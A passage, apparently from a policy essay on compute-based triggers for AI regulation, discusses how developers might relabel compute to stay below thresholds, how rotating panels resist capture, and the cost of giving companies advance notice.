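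The people affected by a trigger will also try to influence it. A developer that spends 55 per cent of its training compute outside pretraining could relabel a fifth of that as pretraining and report 44 per cent, below the trigger. Companies may press for a narrow list of scenarios, and agencies for a wide one that expands their powers. A panel with rotating members, which Mengesha recommends for the registry, would make it harder for either group to control the list. Monitoring can also weaken unintentionally, if the budget shrinks and an annual form replaces weekly tests.

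Finally, rules that change make it harder for companies to plan. A developer that starts a year-long project under one set of duties may finish it under another, and a small firm is less able to absorb the cost. London's approach of fixing the heights and moving the dates would help. The law could set out each response in full, leaving only its starting date uncertain, and give companies a notice period. But notice uses up lead time. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 during six months' notice. To give that notice, a government has to set its trigger about 2.4 times higher and accept more false alarms.
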